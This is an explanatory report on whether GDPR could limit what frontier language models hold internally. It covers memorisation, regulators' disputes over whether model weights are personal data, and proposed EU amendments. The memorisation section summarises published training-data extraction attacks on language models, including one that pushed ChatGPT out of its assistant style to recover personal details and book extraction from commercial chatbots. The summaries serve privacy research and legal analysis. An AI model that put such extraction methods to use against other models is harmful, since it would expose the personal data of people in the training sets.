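# Could data protection law restrict what frontier models are permitted to represent internally?

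## How data protection law works and what a language model contains

Data protection law governs whether organisations may collect information about identifiable people, what they may use it for, how long they may keep it, and what those people can demand of them. The best-known such law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it about people, and the trained models can state facts about named individuals and draw conclusions about their users.

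Data protection law limits the text that goes into a language model and the answers that come out, but it is unsettled whether it also limits what the model may represent internally. The GDPR predates these models, and no statute sets out what they may represent internally, so any restriction has to come from interpreting rules written for files and databases.

### Inside a language model

A language model is a very large formula for continuing a text. A program first cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), gives the example of the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which becomes eight tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and the full stop.

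The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Much simplified, one layer computes

h = f(Wx)

where x is the list coming in, W is a table of weights, f is a fixed simple function, and h is the list that goes on to the next layer. The weights (also called parameters) are the numbers that training fixes, and a large model has many billions of them. They stay the same for every user. The numbers in h are activations. They exist while the model processes one particular text, and a different text produces different ones. After the last layer the model has a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "Mü", the token "ller" usually gets a higher probability than "he", which would begin the German word for effort.

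Training starts from more or less random weights. The developer's software feeds the model a passage, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and shifts all the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes a fact into a particular weight. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, describes the result in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) as "a representation of the knowledge extracted from the training dataset".

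Here, a pattern of numbers "represents" something if it carries information about that thing that someone who knows the pattern can read from it. The mercury in a thermometer represents the temperature in this sense, without understanding anything. Changing a pattern and observing the effect gives better evidence of what it represents. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a pattern in a model's activations that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at a high value, the chatbot's answers turned to the bridge even if the prompt had nothing to do with it. The Hamburg authority cites this experiment as a sign that nobody can adjust single learned elements without risking the working of the whole model, but the experiment also shows that a concept can have an identifiable place among the numbers. A model can also represent something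 that never appears in its output. For example, it can carry the information that a user is probably a nurse and answer the question without mentioning it.

HmbBfDI stresses that, in addition to the model, a chatbot includes an interface, filters on inputs and outputs, and often a database or web search. A fact about someone may therefore come from a page the system has just fetched, with no trace of it in the weights. A company can also block a sentence at the output filter without changing any weights.

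### The GDPR's vocabulary

Suppose a woman wrote on a patient forum, under her own name, that she has type 1 diabetes, and a developer's software copied the page along with millions of others.

Her sentence is personal data. activeMind.legal's *Article 4* reproduces the definition, which covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information need not include a name. According to the Hamburg paper, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has considered IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers under this definition. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the organisation or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Information that relates to nobody identifiable by those means is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it. In the EDPB's view, information can relate to a person even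 when it exists only in a machine-readable form that hides the connection, so encoding alone does not make it anonymous.

Processing means any operation on personal data, and the statutory list of examples includes storage. Copying the woman's post, keeping it, training on it and deleting it all count. The legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier points out in *Generative AI and Data Protection* that the concept is broad enough to bring every stage of a model's life under the GDPR once personal data are involved. The duties fall mainly on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how the data are processed. This is normally the developer during training, but may later be another company that builds a product on the model. Under Article 3 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), the regulation also covers organisations outside the Union that offer goods or services to people in the Union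 or monitor their behaviour there.

Every act of processing needs a legal ground. Consent is the most familiar, but developers cannot ask everyone who has written on the web, so they mostly rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB's test for this ground has three steps. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. This last step takes into account what those people could reasonably expect, which depends partly on the site where they posted and its privacy settings. A post written for fellow patients is therefore harder for a developer to justify using, because the writer may not have expected that use.

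Article 9 of the GDPR, reproduced in Open Casebook's *AI Regulation*, prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories are health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, and some genetic and biometric data. One exception covers data that the person has manifestly made public. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU asked whether the person had intended to do this "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action". The court also held that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. Read literally, this rule would severely restrict anyone who copies large parts of the web.

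Two principles apply throughout. Purpose limitation bars a controller who collected data for one stated purpose from reusing them for an incompatible one. Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. Both depend on stating a purpose in advance, which is difficult for a general-purpose model. Ruschemeier argues that the deeper conflict comes from the quantity of data, because the law relies on people being able to identify each item and each step of its use, and training sets are too large for anyone to review by hand. The European Law Institute, an association that drafts proposals for European legislation, makes the same complaint about legitimate interest in its *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus*, arguing that no developer can weigh interests separately for each data point.

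The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, preferences or behaviour. Profiling is lawful in many circumstances, though Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone.

People have rights of access, correction, erasure and objection against a controller. The French regulator, the CNIL, advises in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that these rights extend to training datasets and to AI models that do not count as anonymous.

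### Who decides, and which texts bind

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The CJEU's interpretation of the regulation is final, and national courts must follow it. When the Hamburg authority wrote its paper, the CJEU had not yet ruled on whether language models store personal data, so the authority based its argument on judgments about other technologies.

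National regulators enforce the law by investigating companies, ordering them to change or stop what they are doing, and imposing fines. Companies can challenge these decisions in court. Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Germany has regional regulators as well as a federal one, which is why Hamburg has its own position.

The data protection statute is binding but written in general terms, and most of what regulators have written specifically about models is advisory, with less force than a decision against a company. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the request of the Irish regulator, which had noted that national authorities held no common position. The EDPB asks regulators to take "utmost account" of the opinion's reasoning and leaves them to assess each model case by case. The opinion does not bind courts, but if a regulator ignores it, the EDPB can take up the matter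 in a procedure that ends in a binding decision. The French guidance has even less force. CNIL's *AI how-to sheets* state that the recommendations "are not binding" and that controllers may depart from them if they can justify it. The Hamburg authority offers its paper as a contribution to debate.

### A diagnosis, a guess and general knowledge

People say that a model "has" information about someone in at least three senses, and diabetes can serve to separate them.

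In the first case, a model has memorised the woman's diagnosis from her post, which may have been copied onto several sites. Given her name followed by "has", the model is likely to continue with "type 1 diabetes". Researchers measure how often models retain such details by trying to extract them. The information persists in every copy of the weights, and the woman may never have used the model.

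When a user asks which insulin pump is easiest to wear while swimming, the model's activations can encode that the user probably has diabetes, even if the training data contained nothing about that user. Researchers can sometimes read traits of this kind with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. The answer may reflect the guess without containing the word "diabetes". The guess may also be wrong, since parents and product designers ask about pumps too. The activations are temporary, but the company may keep the conversation, and anyone who runs the model on it again can reproduce them.

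Finally, the model contains information about what insulin is for and how often people who ask about wearing a pump need one. The GDPR does not cover this information because it has never related to an identifiable person. But combined with one user's message, it is enough to make the guess possible. A rule that made the guess impossible, whatever a user typed, would require removing ordinary medical knowledge from the model.

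A language model can produce a claim about a real person from either memorised facts or general ability. The European Law Institute observes that a model may generate such a claim without any data about that person in its training set, because the claim is statistically plausible. If readers can reasonably relate the output to that person, the institute would treat it as personal data.

Official guidance covers these cases unevenly. The EDPB's opinion is most useful on the memorised diagnosis, because its test of anonymity is whether anyone can obtain data about the people in the training set. The opinion acknowledges that models are "designed to infer", often about other people, but it expressly leaves out any analysis of the rules on special categories and on automated decisions and profiling, which are the rules most obviously relevant to a guess about a user's health.

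### Where a limit could enter

A rule could restrict what a model represents by limiting what goes into its training, what the finished model holds, or what a company uses it to infer or output.

Rules on training are the least disputed. Even HmbBfDI, which denies that language models store personal data, accepts that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR. These rules affect representations indirectly. If the developer removes the woman's post and every copy of it, the model cannot memorise it. Removing the post does not affect the pump question, because a model can learn the connection between pumps and diabetes from text that names no patient.

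Rules on what a model may hold would apply to the weights after training, for instance when a woman asks the developer to erase her diagnosis. They would apply only if the weights were first found to contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board thinks weights can contain personal data, while the Hamburg data protection authority thinks they do not.

The Hamburg authority agrees that people can claim access, correction or erasure for a model's outputs. A company may satisfy such a claim with a filter and leave the representation in place. A rule on inference could reach further into the model. If working out a trait counts as processing in itself, the law applies to a model's guess that a user has diabetes even when nobody ever sees the guess. The European Law Institute regards it as uncertain whether GDPR duties concern only the output that a model actually generates or the model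 as well. Under its own proposal, a company whose model systematically generates personal data about someone would have the same duties as if it stored those data, even though they may not technically be "in the model".

The closest thing to an express rule on what a model may hold is a pending amendment, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new Article 9(5) would require a controller that finds special-category data in a training set or AI model to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the controller would instead have to keep the data from producing outputs or reaching third parties. In an explanation quoted by Out-Law News, the Commission refers to data "memorised in the AI system or AI model" whose removal would mean re-engineering it. Removal would often be hard with a large trained model, and the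 draft would then restrict outputs rather than what the model holds. The draft fits the memorised diagnosis much better than the guess about the swimmer.

The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report by KIberblick, the Council's text keeps both the duty to remove and the fallback. It would also state in the GDPR that developers and operators of AI may rely on legitimate interest, subject to safeguards and the right to object. The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states refused (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and the negotiations that follow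 can still change any part of the text.

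## What models memorise about individuals and how it is measured

Researchers use "memorisation" for several findings that need different tests. Suppose again that a developer trained a model on a woman's forum post about her type 1 diabetes.

- The model has memorised the post verbatim if it can reproduce a passage token for token.
- The memorisation is near-verbatim if a few tokens differ, such as a comma or a spelling.
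- The model has retained a fact about her if it links her name to diabetes however someone words the question, even if it cannot reproduce any sentence of the post.
- Membership inference is a technique for telling whether the post was in the training set. It starts from a copy of the post and recovers no text.

Extraction means recovering memorised content through a model's output. If a model without web access produces a long, distinctive passage that was not in its prompt, the weights must hold that passage in some form. A failed attempt proves much less, because a different prompt might have worked. The results also matter in law. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that a model is itself personal data if someone can extract personal data from it by reasonable means.

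### The prefix test

The standard measurement requires a copy of the training text. A researcher takes a 100-token passage from it, gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and has the model generate 50 more. The passage counts as extractable if the new tokens match the original exactly, and the extraction rate is the share of passages that are extractable. In most published tests the software always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each prefix has only one possible continuation.

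Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, and the same prompt can lead to different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate how probable the exact continuation is:

q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct token given all the text before it, and one run of the model over the passage gives all 50. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, q is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The probability of obtaining the passage at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

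Greedy decoding can miss a passage that random choice would find. One of the paper's examples comes from Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. The correct token ranked first at every position of the continuation except the 37th, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. With random choice, the model produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

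Hayes and colleagues compared the two counts on 10,000 examples from the email archive of the energy company Enron, which is part of Pythia's training data. With greedy decoding, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 1.3% of them. The probabilistic count rose to 9.04% as the researchers allowed more attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

The probabilistic count can also be lower than the greedy one, because hardly any passage qualifies if an attacker has few attempts and wants to be almost certain of success. With the smaller model, it took about 169 attempts per passage before the share extractable with 99.9% probability matched the greedy rate. An attacker seeking contact details could realistically make many attempts, because they can often check a phone number by other means. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same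 test on emails that were not in the training data. Even at a very permissive setting, the model produced under 1% of these, compared with more than 5% of the training emails.

Exact matching also misses copies with trivial differences. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, estimate the total probability of all continuations within a few insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. Allowing two substitutions in 50 tokens gives more than a trillion candidates, so their algorithm searches for the most probable ones and reports a guaranteed minimum. Counting these near-verbatim copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%. This tolerance suits sentences better than numbers, because the forum post would still reveal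 the woman's diabetes with half its commas missing, but a phone number with one wrong digit would not reach its owner.

### Early extraction studies

The first large demonstration of memorisation used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated hundreds of thousands of texts and used statistical signs of memorisation to pick out 1,800 candidates. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Of these, 46 were non-news texts that named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One extract gave the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in a single training document. The model also reproduced text from some pages that were no longer on the web.

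These researchers designed their prompts without access to the training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call what can be recovered this way "extractable" memorisation, and what the prefix test finds "discoverable" memorisation. When they prompted ChatGPT in the ordinary way, they recovered almost nothing, and the model looked far more private than its open competitors. But when they used a technique that pushed it out of its conversational style, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages for $200. Of the 15,000 outputs they examined, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and addresses.

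Nasr and colleagues also tried the standard prefix test on 1,000 passages already extracted from ChatGPT, and the model completed only 3.5% of them exactly. Training a model to behave as an assistant can therefore hide memorised text from this test without removing it from the weights. The technique used to extract the passages did not work on the other commercial models the researchers tried. In *Extracting books from production language models*, however, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still obtained near-verbatim book text from four commercial chatbots from 2025, in two cases without bypassing any safeguard.

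### Low averages and whole books

Nolte and colleagues report estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data verbatim. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) show in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that such averages are a poor guide to how much of any particular text a model has memorised. They tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters and calculated the probability that a model would produce the second half of the window when given the first. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

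Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the books Meta trained it on, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. At a stricter threshold of 1%, researchers could extract 91% of the first *Harry Potter* novel and 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, the model regenerated the whole book almost perfectly.

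The controls make chance an unlikely explanation. When the researchers tested Llama models on books published after their training, no passage came near the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations that appear in many places. By the same reasoning, a developer can report a very low extraction rate even if its model holds one person's details in full.

### How much fits in the weights

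The averages are low because the weights are far too small to hold the training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can store by training small ones on random tokens. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. To calculate how much a model had stored, they took the total bits in the data and subtracted the bits still needed to encode the data with the trained model's help. As they added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

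Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which they put at around 7 terabytes. At their capacity estimate:

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

3.6 gigabytes ÷ 7 terabytes ≈ 0.05%

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

Seven terabytes is a low figure for so many tokens. Plain English text takes about four bytes per token, or 60 terabytes in all, which lowers the share to 0.006%. The capacity figure is also uncertain, because it comes from models with at most 20 million parameters and other methods give lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter from experiments with invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter using a different set-up. Under either estimate, the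 model would hold even less. The same weights must also store the general patterns of language.

So a model cannot store its training data as a hard disk would. It could still contain data about a particular person, because personal details are short. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so one millionth of the model's capacity, 28,800 bits, could hold more than 800 such numbers, not counting the bits needed to link each one to a name.

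### What raises memorisation

If the space is so limited, a model can memorise only some passages. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that extraction increases with the number of copies of a passage in the training data, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. All three relationships are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of a given factor increases extraction by about the same amount.

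Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, because each copy shifts the weights in the same direction again. The GPT-2 study tested this with a list of web links from a single document, which contained some of the links many times. The largest version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link in the researchers' sample that occurred at least 33 times. The smallest version reproduced none in the same test. Hayes and colleagues also found that phone numbers with more copies in Pythia's training data were extracted at a higher rate.

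Very little training text may be extractable if it appears only once. Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text after carefully removing all duplicates. Once the dataset was large enough, the models reproduced training passages no more often than passages outside the training set, so the passages they still reproduced were easy to predict anyway. Real training sets still contain many duplicates, even though developers try to remove them.

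A longer prompt reveals more of what a model's weights already contain. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. They could not extract some other passages, however long the prefix was. How much a model memorises also depends on its developer's choices. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%.

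The strongest candidates for memorisation are unusual strings that occur many times in the training data. A model can predict unusual content, such as a random string or an uncommon surname, only by storing it individually, because general patterns don't help. GPT-2 had memorised an 87-character random string that appeared ten times, all in one document. Repetition also matters, because a model has few chances to learn a fact that appears in few places. Contact details are often both unusual and repeated, for example when someone's email signature appears under hundreds of archived messages.

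### Details and facts about people

Most extraction studies count passages of any kind, but a few recent ones look specifically at personal data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) tested Pythia models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from their training data, prompting them with the text that came before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest model 2.7%. Pythia is several years old and tiny by 2026 standards, but researchers still use it because they can search its training data, whereas the companies behind frontier models do not publish theirs.

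Some apparent leaks are guesses. Many email addresses consist of a person's name and an employer's domain, and a model that sees both in the prompt can put the address together without having memorised it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) presents a test that controls for such cues.

Extraction tests can also underestimate what a model has memorised. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) examined 757 pairs of people and email addresses from the Enron archive. The researchers recovered 27.0% of the addresses from the model at first, and 77.7% after some further training. Much of what the first test missed was apparently still in the weights, although guessable addresses may account for part of the increase.

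The prefix test cannot detect a fact that the model has learned from many differently worded texts. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) measures such facts by comparing the probability the model assigns to the true answer, such as a person's place of birth, with the probabilities it assigns to plausible false ones. The comparison is repeated with several wordings of the question. Staufer tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, on facts about 200 people. The models had memorised more about people with a larger web presence, and larger models had memorised more.

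This method cannot show for certain whether a model has learned anything about a particular person. A model may favour Italy as the birthplace of someone called Giulia Rossi purely because of the name, and ruling that out would require a comparison with a model trained without Rossi's data. The method also takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database that has no entry for most people.

Studies of general knowledge find the same dependence on fame. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall of facts improves with model size and with how often a topic appears, and cites earlier work in which accuracy closely followed the number of training documents that mentioned the subject. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least-read and most-read fifths of Wikipedia pages, testing separately whether a model had encoded a fact and whether it could state it when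 asked directly. The two groups differed by only about five percentage points in encoding, but by far more in recall. A wrong answer about an obscure person is therefore poor evidence that the model holds nothing on them. However, most people get less exposure than even the subject of a little-read Wikipedia page.

These findings explain why one model can hold almost nothing about most people and a great deal about a few. The model stores only a tiny fraction of a bit per token of the average passage, and someone who appears in one or two documents will usually leave no recoverable trace. A head of state appears in millions of documents, in many different wordings, so the model can answer many kinds of questions about them. Between these extremes are private individuals whose details many sites have copied. The woman with diabetes would be in this group if other sites had republished her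 post often enough, and she might not know that they had.

### Membership inference

She might also want to know whether the developer trained the model on her post. Membership inference tries to answer this using only the model. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the post and, if the prediction is better than some cut-off, concludes that the post was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a more elaborate approach, introduced by Shokri and colleagues, that trains imitation models with and without a given record and learns how their outputs differ.

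The technique can succeed where extraction fails. Morris and colleagues found cases in which it identified training passages almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 out of 1, although none could be extracted. But these models were small and had little training data. The score fell towards 0.5, which is random guessing, as the data grew relative to the model. They predict that the simple version will fail on the average passage once a model has about 100 training tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model in the capacity calculation has 1,875.

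Stronger attacks do somewhat better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the best attacks by training many reference models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the attack ranked a random training text above a random outside text less than 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Newer attacks often test instead whether a developer used an entire dataset, by adding up weak signals from many records. That could help the owner of the patient forum, but the woman has only one post, and unless it was copied many times, she would need the developer's records to find out whether it was used.

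## Are model weights personal data?

The argument that they are has four steps:

1. Weights carry information from the training data.
2. Some of that information relates to individual people.
3. Someone can identify those people by means reasonably likely to be used.
4. Whoever holds the weights is therefore processing personal data.

Suppose a model continues a woman's name with "type 1 diabetes" because it memorised her forum post. If all four steps hold, the company that stores the model is storing her diagnosis, even if nobody asks about her. Denmark's data protection regulator took a position against this view in 2023, and Hamburg's (HmbBfDI) published the fullest official case against it in July 2024. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. Both sides broadly agree on how a model works but differ over how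 the law should describe it.

### Do weights carry the information?

HmbBfDI first points out that tokens are only fragments. For example, "ogen" appears in both "gelogen" ("lied") and "personenbezogen" ("personal", as in personal data). Training produces embeddings, lists of numbers that relate the tokens to one another. According to the authority, the model keeps only general patterns from the texts, nobody can fully rebuild the training set from them, and every output is a new composition. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key can fully restore an encrypted text but no key can fully restore a training set. In the United States, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026) likewise describes parameters as probability distributions over token sequences, unlike the rows of a database.

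But a model can retain information without keeping the text it came from. The EDPB considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a different form from the original but still recoverable. Nolte and colleagues point out that the format makes no legal difference, since a JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data although nobody can read it directly. The technology lawyer David Rosenthal gives the example of a scanned CV in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), published on the website of his law firm, VISCHER. The image file contains only numbers, and software has to display it before anyone can read the CV. Rosenthal adds that the Hamburg authority looked only at tokens and embeddings, while a model also stores associations in its many other layers. On the encryption point, the weights can retain the woman's diagnosis even if they don't retain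 the rest of the training set.

Nolte and colleagues also tested this by changing a model's weights. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". After the researchers edited some of the weights, it answered "Macron", while its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. That would be hard to explain if the weights held only general patterns of language. But the model still answered "Trump" when they reworded the prompt, so the edit had changed only part of what the model stored.

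HmbBfDI makes a stronger point when it warns that a plausible statement about someone does not prove memorisation. A program that pairs random names with random dates produces birthdays without containing any. To show that a language model can do something similar, Rosenthal asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for people's birthdays. Rosenthal varied the wording and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. For Donald Trump, the answer was 14 June 1946 each time. For the privacy activist Max Schrems, it was always in October 1987, but the day varied between the 3rd, 9th, 11th and 14th. When Rosenthal wrote "Maximilian" instead of "Max", the most common answer was the 11th.

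Rosenthal concludes that the model contained Trump's birthday, but that it contained only a month and year of birth for the name "Max Schrems" and filled in the day. Stable answers are useful evidence that a model stores a fact, but they don't prove it, because a model can also guess consistently.

### Does the information relate to a person?

HmbBfDI's main legal argument is that nothing in the weights relates to a particular person. It argues that the things the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, all point to a particular person or to an object that belongs to one. A token such as "ller" does not, and its tendency to follow "Mü" is a fact about German. On this view, there is no need to ask whether anyone could identify the person, because the information concerns nobody. Rosenthal reports that Flemming Moos published an article to the same effect at about the same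 time.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU restated that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Whether a model meets this test depends on how much of the model one looks at. A written diagnosis concerns the patient, although no single letter in it does. Likewise, a model's strong tendency to continue a particular woman's name with "type 1 diabetes" concerns her by its content, even though none of the tokens does so alone.

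The Danish regulator compares a model to a statistical report, which contains only aggregates even if it was made from personal data. This comparison fits some models well. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) explains that the few coefficients in a simple linear regression come from summary statistics and are themselves aggregates. But a large model can retain details of individual records. Nolte and colleagues add that a user can get information about someone by typing their name into a language model, which nobody can do with a statistical report.

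The Danish regulator accepts that attackers can sometimes re-identify people from a model. Francis, Do and Gray report in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the regulator would treat such an attack as a data breach but still not class the model as personal data. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the GDPR defines a breach as a security failure affecting personal data that someone was already storing or otherwise processing.

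Markus Wünschelbaum, an adviser to the Hamburg commissioner, raised another objection, speaking for himself. He said that the GDPR does not recognise a "probable" piece of personal data, and that regulators cannot fine a company because it might hold some. Schrems replied that an order to stop, delete or correct needs less proof than a fine. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes both.

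A language model chooses every word by probability, but if it gives the woman's diagnosis nearly every time, that randomness is no reason to doubt that it contains the diagnosis. Rosenthal compares this to an employer's computer logs, which are personal data even though a colleague may occasionally have used the machine. By contrast, we don't know whether an untested model has memorised anything about her, so Wünschelbaum's argument is reasonable until someone tests it. The EDPB counts inaccurate information about a person as personal data, so the diagnosis need not be correct.

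Germany's federal regulator, unlike Hamburg's, has treated memorisation as a practical problem. According to IAPP's *The stakes of data memorization in AI models*, it held a public consultation on how developers could lawfully deal with "memorized data".

### Can anyone identify the person?

Some models exist to provide personal data, such as one that a developer has trained to imitate a particular person's voice. The EDPB says that these can never be anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant "for any data subject", meaning for every person in the training data:

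- that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators are to consider the training data, the model's design, who has access to it and what else those people know. They are also to consider the cost and time of finding any missing information, and how technology is likely to develop. This includes the means available to the developer, to others who might use the model, and to third parties who were never supposed to have it. The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation, and the developer has to supply the evidence. If the developer's documents do not support a claim of anonymity, the regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

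A frontier model will struggle to pass this test for every person. A low average extraction rate is not enough if one person's details can be extracted reliably. Most of the people a model can describe in detail are famous, but the GDPR's definition of personal data has no exception for public figures or published facts. A model that learned a president's date of birth in training and reliably states it appears to fail. Nolte and colleagues read the opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. The EDPB does not go that far and leaves regulators to decide model by model. Critics have called the opinion vague, but *A critical assessment of EDPB Opinion 28/2024* (Stalla-Bourdillon and Rossi, 2025) argues that the board had to reject the claim that storing a model never involves personal data.

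HmbBfDI argues that nobody is reasonably likely to use the known extraction methods. Under CJEU case law, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The authority notes that attacks on models require expertise, and that attackers need the training data to check whether a result is real. The $200 cost of the well-known attack that recovered training text from ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the researchers' work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Bypassing a developer's safeguards may also be a crime in Germany.

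Most of this is irrelevant if an ordinary question is enough to identify someone. Rosenthal argues that the prompt is the means of identification. Nobody can tell from the weights alone what information they contain or whom it concerns, but a prompt containing the woman's name retrieves her diagnosis and shows that it is hers. Researchers need the training data to prove that a model has memorised something, but a neighbour can get the diagnosis without that data by typing in her name.

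Rosenthal therefore classes the memorised facts as pseudonymised data, meaning that nobody can attribute them to a person without additional information held elsewhere. Nolte and colleagues report that Veale, Binns and Edwards had already made that comparison in a 2018 paper, *Algorithms that remember*.

Rosenthal thinks whether a model contains personal data depends on who uses it and what they are likely to ask. A company that uses a model only to translate machine manuals has no reason to ask about the woman, so for that company the model contains no personal data about her. The provider of a public chatbot must expect questions about celebrities. But Rosenthal thinks that, until someone shows otherwise, the provider could maintain that nobody will ask about private individuals. This claim is the weakest part of the argument, because people routinely look up neighbours, dates and job applicants.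 It also fits badly with the EDPB's test, which includes personal data that users obtain unintentionally.

### The same weights in different hands

*EDPS v SRB* is the CJEU's main recent ruling on whether the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the information linking codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive the data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

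The court made three findings, which it summarises in CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025):

- An opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it.
- Coded data are not personal data for everyone just because a key exists. They may not be personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them.
- The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments. The SRB could identify the authors, and for this duty only its own position mattered.

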